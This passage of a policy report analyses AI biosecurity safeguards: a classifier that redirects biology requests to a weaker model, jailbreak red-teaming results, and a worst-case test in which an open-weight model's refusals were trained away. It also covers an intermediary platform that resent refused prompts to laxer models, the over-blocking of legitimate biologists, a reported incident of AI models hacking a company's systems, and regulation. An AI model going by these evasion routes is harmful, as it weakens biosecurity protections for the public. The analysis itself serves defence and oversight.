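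The fallback model changes over time. By August it was Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic also treats as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic said that Opus 5 lacked Fable 5's level of biological capability, but did not compare their scores in the announcement. Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Because Fable 5 falls back to the newest Opus model, each upgrade can weaken its biological safeguard even if the classifier stays the same. Anthropic could address this by publishing the gap between the two models on its CB-2 tests at every upgrade, or by keeping an older model as the fallback for biology.

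### The cost to users and the red-teaming record

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. This figure covers every topic and every kind of user, so it is a poor measure of the effect on biologists. If 3% of sessions concerned biology, Fable 5 could have redirected all of them and the figure could still have been above 95%. Anthropic said it knew the block would frustrate people with legitimate biology questions.

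Independent evaluators also had trouble. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. Testers who used the API got refusals unless they enabled the fallback. A careless evaluator could therefore report a mix of the two models' scores as Fable 5's, or count refusals as wrong answers.

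The red-teaming results that Anthropic published at launch mostly concerned cybersecurity. Bug bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours on the cyber classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. An outside partner made single harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. The system card has a section on attempts to break the cyber safeguards but no equivalent for biology.

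The breadth of the biology block made it somewhat harder to evade. Attackers usually disguise a dangerous question as a harmless one from the same field, but this does not work if harmless questions also trigger the classifier. They would have to disguise it as a question from outside biology. Anthropic gave up part of this advantage when it narrowed the block, so evidence of how well the classifier resists disguised requests became more important.

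### The August revision

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier. Staff had rewritten its constitution, the rules that separate restricted from allowed content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

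| | Treatment after the revision |
|---|---|
| Everyday health questions, such as what a laboratory result means | Far fewer fallbacks |
| Biology in education | Far fewer fallbacks |
| Clinical tasks for healthcare professionals | More help from Fable 5 |
| Virology, toxicology and molecular design | Still sent to Opus 5 |
| Professional biology research and drug development | Still restricted, with fuller access planned for vetted users |

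The revision mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research. The company also kept a safety margin, so some requests that are very likely harmless still trigger a fallback.

Anthropic described the change as a reduction in false positives, but the change combines two kinds of improvement. In June, the classifier was supposed to block almost all biology, so it was working as intended when it redirected a homework question that the new rules would allow. The announcement does not separate how much of the 85% reduction came from the decision to permit more and how much came from the classifier getting better at telling similar requests apart.

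It also gives no detection rate for harmful requests. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The drop in fallbacks cannot confirm this, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose the June classifier redirected 100,000 biology requests, 100 of them dangerous, and the August version redirected 15,000 of the same requests, including all 100 dangerous ones. The reduction would be 85%. It would be 85.05% if the August version missed 50 of the dangerous requests and was otherwise identical.

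Detection of openly dangerous requests probably did not get worse. The questions Anthropic stopped blocking, such as those about symptoms and schoolwork, have little to do with weapons research, and the most sensitive fields remained blocked. It is much less clear that detection is as good for dangerous requests disguised as clinical or educational questions, because those are the categories Anthropic unblocked.

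The share of a fixed set of harmful requests that each version caught would help to settle the question, as would the results of red-teaming the new version with disguised requests. Publishing either would not help an attacker much. Anthropic published comparable figures in 2025, when it tested how quickly it could repair its classifiers, and OpenAI published catch rates for the monitors on ChatGPT agent.

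Anthropic's next Risk Report came out on 14 August, a week after the revision, but it covered events only up to 15 July, so it could not assess the narrower classifier. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of these reports, had not done so.

### Working scientists in the September threat report

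In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described misuse that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases concerned biology. All the people involved were working scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company did not claim they intended harm. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, the company suspected that each had links to a government or military in a country where it does not allow access to Claude, or had deliberately hidden their location and identity.

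In one case in May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reported that the request had come through an intermediary platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude rejected a prompt, the platform automatically sent it to other AI models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator regained access with new identities.

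That platform's own fallback system redirected requests in order to find a model that would comply, whereas Anthropic redirects them to limit the help a user gets.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on an animal virus with pandemic potential. Anthropic's classifiers kept this person from using its more capable models. The company estimated that the weaker models gave only limited uplift, mostly in data analysis and study design. This is the best evidence from real use that restricting someone to a weaker model can reduce the danger. However, the estimate is Anthropic's own, and the researcher still got weeks of help.

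The remaining cases involved a grant application from a state-associated infectious disease laboratory and two projects on toxins.

The novice threat model that Anthropic adopted for Claude Opus 4 does not describe these users well. Scientists can check the model's answers and may already have laboratories, materials and colleagues, so the practical barriers that stop most novices may not stop them. Their questions also look like part of their jobs, which most of them are.

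It makes sense to plan for trained, state-linked scientists as well as novices. The five cases do not show that novices no longer pose a risk, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its report, not a representative sample of everyone who attempts misuse. Scientists also leave more for investigators to trace, such as affiliations and grant applications, while a novice whose first question set off a classifier might never be investigated.

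The cases also do not test Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic found no biological misuse of Fable or Mythos models, but Fable 5 had been available for less than three of the nine months. The scientists in the report used Anthropic's other models, including the Opus models that Fable 5 redirects biology questions to. If state-linked researchers find Opus models useful enough to go to such trouble to use them, redirection leaves some of the risk in place.

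### Vetting scientists instead of reading their questions

In the grant application case, Anthropic was suspicious partly because of the institution behind the request. A classifier that has access only to the conversation may be unable to identify that institution. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic admitted a classifier cannot both allow the scientific benefit and prevent the harm.

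Monitoring over a longer period can supply some of the missing information. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days, partly so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. This should help against a scientist who asks for a little at a time, but a research project can last for years, and the retained traffic covers only a month of it.

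Trusted access addresses the question of who the user is. At launch, Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists a version of Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. The plan became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers verified professionals several Claude models with safeguards that allow more biological work. Access to the newest Mythos model is open to vetted individuals as well as organisations, so an independent researcher has a better chance of getting access than under OpenAI's programme, which is for institutions.

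The programme matters more for Fable 5 than it would for a model with a narrow block, because it is the main way for professional biologists to use the model's full abilities. The grant application named civilian scientists as its authors, so a check on their identities and qualifications could have cleared them without revealing the military institute. Anthropic therefore needs to vet who funds and directs the work as well as who uses the model.

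### Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and the pause

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have stronger scientific reasoning than their predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these models again places them at CB-1 and below CB-2, a judgement the company held "with some uncertainty". Anthropic kept Fable 5's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. Its help page for the two Fable models still lists a large fraction of dual-use biology requests among those that may fall back.

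MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the CB-2 decision depended mostly on the model's failure to show expert judgement and original ideas in exercises with people. Some of these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. This is a serious weakness because, as models pass more of the automated tests, the decision depends more on the opinions of a few reviewers, and a different few might have reached the opposite conclusion. Larger panels would help, as would deciding before testing how many reviewers must see expert-level work for Anthropic to treat a model as CB-2.

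Anthropic's overall risk ratings make it hard to follow how its view has changed. In February, it thought its best model gave well-resourced attackers no uplift, and it rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. In June, it thought Mythos 5 could give them significant uplift and rated the risk as low but higher than for any previous model. According to Webull's account, the August Risk Report again rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty. New safeguards may have offset some of the increase in capability, but outsiders can learn very little from a label that stays the same through such a change. A numerical range, even a wide one, would show whether the estimate had moved.

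Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Three weeks later, Dario Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported that the company had already postponed some launches for this reason and was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety-related work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* added that Amodei called the delays costly.

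The pause reversed Anthropic's June decision to use a very broad block to avoid a delay. One possible reason is that biology was unusually easy to block. If the weak filters are the ones for cybersecurity, a similarly broad block would remove much of what programmers pay for, so a delay may be preferable. The announcement was about misuse in general, so it does not establish that the biology classifiers were the problem.

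Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the whole announcement, pointing out that the 5.2 models came out ten days before Anthropic's stock market debut and that the company alone decides when its work is good enough to end the pause. The second objection is stronger, because outsiders cannot tell whether the company has kept a promise to wait for "better" filters, while the sale of existing models does not show that it is releasing newer ones too early. Anthropic could make the promise checkable by stating, before it resumes releases, what share of harmful requests the filters must catch, how many legitimate ones they may block, and who outside the company will confirm the results.

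## Open-weight models and safeguards that users can remove

Anthropic could narrow Fable 5's biology block two months after release because the model runs on computers the company controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. It can't enforce classifiers, monitoring or bans on copies that other people run, and it can't take those copies back. A test score that would justify releasing a hosted model with strong safeguards may therefore be a reason not to publish the weights.

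### Testing a model that attackers can modify

In the quantitative safety case, safeguards reduce risk by making each attacker spend time evading them. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, because one person can remove the refusals and share the altered copy, which leaves everyone else with almost nothing to evade. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have already published altered versions of many open models. In 2026, RAND tested several open-weight models and found that they were comparable in capability to frontier models and that many capable actors could remove their safeguards.

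Attackers can train an open-weight model further as well as remove its refusals, so testing it without refusals is not enough. Suppose a model scores 50% on a biology test without refusals and 60% after specialised training. The company has to plan for 60% if it publishes the weights, rather than the 50% it could plan for if it kept them secure.

An evaluation of an open-weight model also has to allow for better methods of removing safeguards, since copies of the model will still be around when those methods arrive. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum warned that AI systems may help users restore abilities that developers had filtered out of specialised biological tools. Changes that require an expert today may require much less skill in a few years. The commitment in the safety case to correct problems within a month does not help with copies already released, so any margin of safety has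 to be there on the day of release.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, less than three weeks after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold as released. OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could train it to reach High, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

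Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI modified gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests and then to get better at biology, including by searching the web. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

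| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models | Against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' combined answers |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Below the median expert |
| Long questions about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference | Above the experts |
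| Errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better | Below OpenAI's threshold |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High. The group also applied this conclusion to chemistry, although the tests in the model card were about biology.

Much of the case for releasing gpt-oss relied on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. But when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it had argued that its earlier models were already close to that threshold. In outside tests, SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average. It had also found ChatGPT agent similar to o3 in most respects. OpenAI was therefore more cautious about ChatGPT agent, which it could still fix after release, than about gpt-oss, which it couldn't.

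There were some grounds for treating ChatGPT agent and gpt-oss differently. ChatGPT agent was better at combining many sources, and gpt-oss was scored after an expensive attack that few novices could carry out. But the gpt-oss release was irreversible, so it needed a larger safety margin, and comparing the model with o3 was a poor way to show that margin.

OpenAI let three sets of outside reviewers criticise the method before release. They made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11. Some of these changes made the test harder to pass. For example, OpenAI gave its simulated attacker more training data on faulty protocols and added a test on unpublished protocols, whose answers the model could not have found online.

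### The argument from models already available

OpenAI's answer to its second question was that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. For this to justify a release, four things have to be true:

1. A capable attacker could raise the new model only to a certain level.
2. Existing open models already reach roughly that level.
3. Attackers can obtain and use those models as easily as the new one.
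4. Nobody can withdraw the existing models, so holding back the new one would not take the capability away.

If all four conditions hold, publishing the model adds little risk. NIST's proxy model comparison uses similar reasoning and has the same weakness when the reference model is dangerous.

The estimate of what an attacker could achieve comes from one team's attempt. Wallace and colleagues had strong training methods but fairly little specialised data and only basic software tools. They acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

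The comparison with existing models was probably too harsh on gpt-oss in one respect, because OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the rival models. With the same retraining, they might have matched it on every test. However, gpt-oss clearly beat them on unpublished protocols, the test that best separates understanding from memory. OpenAI claimed only that some open model came close to gpt-oss on most of the tests.

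Ease of use is harder to judge from scores. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single high-end processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one can run with 16 gigabytes. If another model gets the same score but needs a rack of such processors, far fewer people can run it. Wallace and colleagues note that their comparison leaves out how easy models are to run and retrain.

Nobody can withdraw existing open-weight models, but a company can patch or retire a closed model that it hosts. The existence of a closed model is therefore a much weaker reason to publish the weights of an equally capable one.

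The comparative case for releasing gpt-oss depends heavily on what competitors do. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which SecureBio found generally weaker than the modified version of gpt-oss. Partway through the process, two Chinese companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were competitive with the modified version. These releases strengthened the case, although gpt-oss itself had not become any safer.

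The main objection to judging an open model by how much it adds to those already available is that small increases add up. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on some test, experts consider 60% dangerous, and each new release scores three points higher than the last. The seventh release would score 61%, even though every developer could truthfully have said that its model added little to what was already available.

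Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as the increase. OpenAI's first question does that, because the High threshold doesn't change as other open models improve. Once those models have passed the threshold, this absolute test forbids releasing another model that passes it, while the comparative test in the second question allows it.

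Open models may have reached that point. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI put the model only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks. If so, GLM-5.2 is probably well ahead of Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections.

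### Filtering the training data

Unlike refusal training, filtering the training data could protect a model even after release, because it aims to leave the dangerous knowledge out altogether.

In the most encouraging experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, filtering material related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times better than existing safeguards that developers add after the main training.

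But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most where the missing knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. The models were also small, with about a seventeenth as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, and a larger model might infer more from the data left after filtering.

OpenAI had less success with a milder version. It removed some hazardous material from the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After refusals were trained out of both models, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training it on more biology.

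Both inferences are weak because the two models differed in other ways. The result also doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Removing half the texts on a subject from the training data may barely reduce what a model learns about it, even though removing all of them would reduce it substantially.

The evidence is less favourable for models that work with genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to Evo 2, whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. The tests measure how well a model captures the structure of viral genomes, predicts the effects of mutations, and predicts how virulent a virus is. When the researchers tested the original model and modified versions, they found that modification recovered part of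 the filtered knowledge and that some of it was already present in the original.

The recovered capability was still too poor to be of much use to an attacker. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the study, reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between the model's predictions and the actual effects of mutations, which means the predictions accounted for roughly 4% of the variation. The study also covered only one model. It is good evidence that developers cannot assume filtering has worked, but it provides little evidence about how dangerous a better sequence model would be after the same treatment.

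Few developers seem to have gone even this far. The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (November 2025) recorded no tamper-resistant safeguards on the published weights of two leading Chinese models, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3.

### What safeguards on closed models achieve

The value of safeguards on closed models depends partly on how soon open-weight models match those models' capabilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated the delay by taking each major open model's score on a general capability index and finding the first publicly available closed model to match it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, matched a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177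 days earlier.

For both of those Claude models, Anthropic sends a large share of biology questions to a weaker model. Within six months of each launch, people could download an open model of similar general ability. The index doesn't measure biology, though, so an open model could match Fable 5 overall and still be much worse at designing experiments. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

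Other estimates from 2026 are slightly longer. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly overall to a closed model released about six months earlier. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a gap of four to seven months, for cybersecurity only.

One answer is that the safeguards still prevent misuse until an equally capable open model appears. In the safety case's invented example, an unprotected assistant led to 0.408 extra successful attacks a year. Perfect safeguards would prevent about 0.10 successful attacks if the open model appeared after 93 days, and about 0.20 if it appeared after 177 days. By then, the developer of the closed model may have a better one to protect. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

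The delay may be longer for a lone attacker, because the best open models need expensive hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported on a study by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. The files for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, total about 1.56 terabytes, and running it takes at least eight top-end processors. The best open model that fits on one processor scored 23 points lower than the best overall. An attacker could instead use a large model through a hosting company, but that company could add its own filters and monitoring.

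The other answer is that the safeguards mostly burden legitimate users, since a serious attacker can switch to an open model while honest users put up with the refusals. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports a cybersecurity example in which Hugging Face, which hosts open models, asked closed models for help during an attack on its systems. Their safeguards blocked the requests, so it defended itself with one of Z.ai's open models.

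The best figures for biology are in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which tested 52 models on 542 expert-written prompts. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts, while the most cautious model refused almost all of them. SecureBio concluded that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available.

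In the same test, almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and even the lowest scorer answered 75%. Most of the wrongly refused questions were close to dangerous subjects. This suggests that good safeguards on closed models can have little effect on ordinary users, even if they hinder virologists.

This evidence supports keeping narrow safeguards, because they have few drawbacks, delay some attackers and give the developer a chance to notice misuse. The state-linked scientists whom Anthropic caught in 2026 went to considerable trouble to use Claude when less restricted models were available, so attackers don't always switch. A broad block like the one on Fable 5 is harder to justify once an open model of equal biological ability is out, because it still hinders researchers after most of the protection has gone. Developers could review such blocks whenever an open model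 matches theirs on biological tests, rather than general ones.

### What open-weight developers publish

Such a review would be difficult now because most open-weight developers publish little about dangerous capabilities. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed evaluation practices suited to open models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four practices they checked for, and most followed none.

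Moonshot has been unusually open about cybersecurity. The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the company removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. This lowered the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's score. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the announcement as mostly a list of benchmark gains, with one section on the effort to limit the model's ability to write working attacks. Moonshot does not appear to have published a comparable test for biology.

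Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a version of the comparative argument, and a permissive one if the frontier includes closed models. A developer could then publish a model as capable as the best closed one, giving everyone unrestricted use of abilities that other companies restrict with classifiers. If Moonshot adopts a rule for biology, it would do better to compare its models with other open ones and also set an absolute limit.

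Z.ai has also concentrated on cybersecurity. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, and the model refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai first gave only selected security partners access to the model's successor, GLM-5.3. Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of evaluation with those partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

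A staged release like this is one of the few controls an open-weight developer has, and it would work just as well for biology. Two weeks is enough time for benchmarks and expert probing but far too short for a laboratory trial with novices. The period is also useful only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights when the results are bad.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

Even a careful developer can't control what others publish, so part of the protection has to come from outside the model. RAND's layered strategy has nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, partly through better safeguards for open models. One expands screening of customers and orders for materials that could go into a biological weapon. Two detect misuse by monitoring how AI models are used and sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The other three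 discourage attacks by providing early warning, tracing the attacker, and responding quickly to an outbreak.

The screening measure and the three deterrents work the same way whichever model an attacker uses. Monitoring AI use is much less effective against someone who runs a private copy of a model, although a DNA supplier can still report a suspicious order.

DNA synthesis screening is the most direct of these defences against a novice with an open model, because even with excellent advice the novice still has to get the material. The supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who is ordering it. Suppliers should assume that some customers will have help in avoiding these checks. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for such help when its biological classifiers were off, and people who run an open model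 on their own machines have no classifiers to get past. Suppliers therefore need to test their screening against people using capable, unrestricted models, as AI developers test their safeguards with red teams.

RAND expects some of its measures to take years to build, but Raschka's figures suggest that safeguards on closed models hold back a given level of ability for only three to six months. RAND also found that several of the measures become ineffective if the United States acts alone. Anyone in the world can download an open-weight model, and a customer whom an American DNA supplier turns away can try a supplier in a country with no screening rules.

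## What developers must show regulators and outside reviewers

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require the largest AI developers to explain how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do about the results. None sets a maximum score on a biology test or a minimum catch rate for a classifier. Developers still choose their own thresholds and safeguards, as they do under NIST's voluntary draft, but they must now put their reasons in writing. The EU requires far more evidence than either state, and its regulator sees more of it than the public does.

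### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure.

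The *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance in some other way.

Every signatory must assess the risk that its model will enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It writes a framework that divides this risk into tiers defined by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. These tiers work like the capability thresholds that companies had already adopted voluntarily.

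A signatory may release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable after adding a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, abilities that testers failed to bring out, and safeguards that attackers get past or disable.

The company then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Among other things, the report must contain:

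- the reasons why the risk is acceptable, details of the safety margin, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- an estimate of the risk, with a comparison between the model with its safeguards and the model at its full capability
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each
- a description of every safeguard and its limitations
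- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision

The comparison of risk with and without safeguards is the most useful item for judging a safeguard, because the company has to explain how much danger its safeguards remove. But the Code lets the company give this estimate as a label such as "moderate" instead of a number, and such a label can be as uninformative as Anthropic's risk ratings.

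A signatory must update the report if something seriously undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with a few exceptions. If a deliberate change to the model is what undermines those reasons, the signatory must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A company that wanted to narrow a broad biology block, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, would probably have to finish a new assessment first if its original argument relied on the block.

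The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A company that the AI Office thinks is acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first supplies an interim version. The interim version must explain why the risk is acceptable but can leave out the test results. A model may therefore be in use for three weeks before the AI Office can check the explanation against those results.

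Signatories have to disclose much less to the public. They need to publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm alert, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

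The Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which it has held with companies since 2025. How much these dialogues achieve will depend on whether the AI Office has enough experts to question a long technical report. The chairs and vice-chairs of the group behind the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

The Code also exempts a company from its security commitments for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones, so a closed model could qualify for the exemption soon after release. The exemption is reasonable if the open model is also better at biology, but if it is better only overall, thieves could still gain dangerous capabilities by stealing the closed model.

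### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The most extensive duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer of that size must publish and follow a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards in response to test results, and reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results, and how far third parties were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, so the same duties apply when a covered developer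 releases an open-weight model.

SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a model's expert-level help with a biological weapon will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Information doesn't count towards this risk if the public can get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't argue that its model adds no risk because a rival's chatbot already gives the same answers. Clymer and colleagues chose a similar baseline for their safety case.

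California's SB 53 lets developers redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential risk summaries, normally every three months, but these cover only a company's internal use of its models. The law does not require a developer to give any official the full evidence behind a public release.

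The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Promising only "appropriate safeguards" is much less risky than promising that classifiers will catch 95% of dangerous requests on a named test, because the developer would break the law if the classifiers caught only 90%. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

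A developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It could therefore revise a threshold two weeks before releasing a model and wait until two weeks after the release to explain why.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but most of its definition of these incidents depends on actual harm. Anthropic's classifier outage, which lasted about eleven months without any known harm, would probably not have qualified. Under the EU Code, discovering such an outage would be grounds for updating the Model Report if the company's argument assumed that the classifiers were on. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports another gap in SB 53, which did not cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked into another company's systems.

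New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

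The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the frameworks that California and New York require as identical, but the wording of the two laws differs slightly. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" thresholds and safeguards, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended act, requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's attorney general might use those words to challenge a vague framework.

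| | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the documents | The AI Office gets the full Model Report | The public gets the framework and transparency report; the Office of Emergency Services gets internal-use summaries and incident reports | The public gets the same documents; a new office in the Department of Financial Services gets the confidential ones |
| What developers can withhold | From the public, sensitive details; from the AI Office, only what national security law requires | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, with an explanation | Same as California |
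| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Position in December 2026 | Enforcement powers in force since August | In force since January | In force from January 2027 |

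More state rules are likely. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a Washington think tank. On 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### The same safety claim under each law

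Suppose a company says that "our classifiers reduce biological misuse risk to an acceptable level". In its tests, the classifiers caught 95% of a set of dangerous requests, and its red team failed to find a universal jailbreak.

| What a reviewer would ask | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| What is an acceptable level? | A measurable tier, a justification and a safety margin | A description of how the company sets thresholds |
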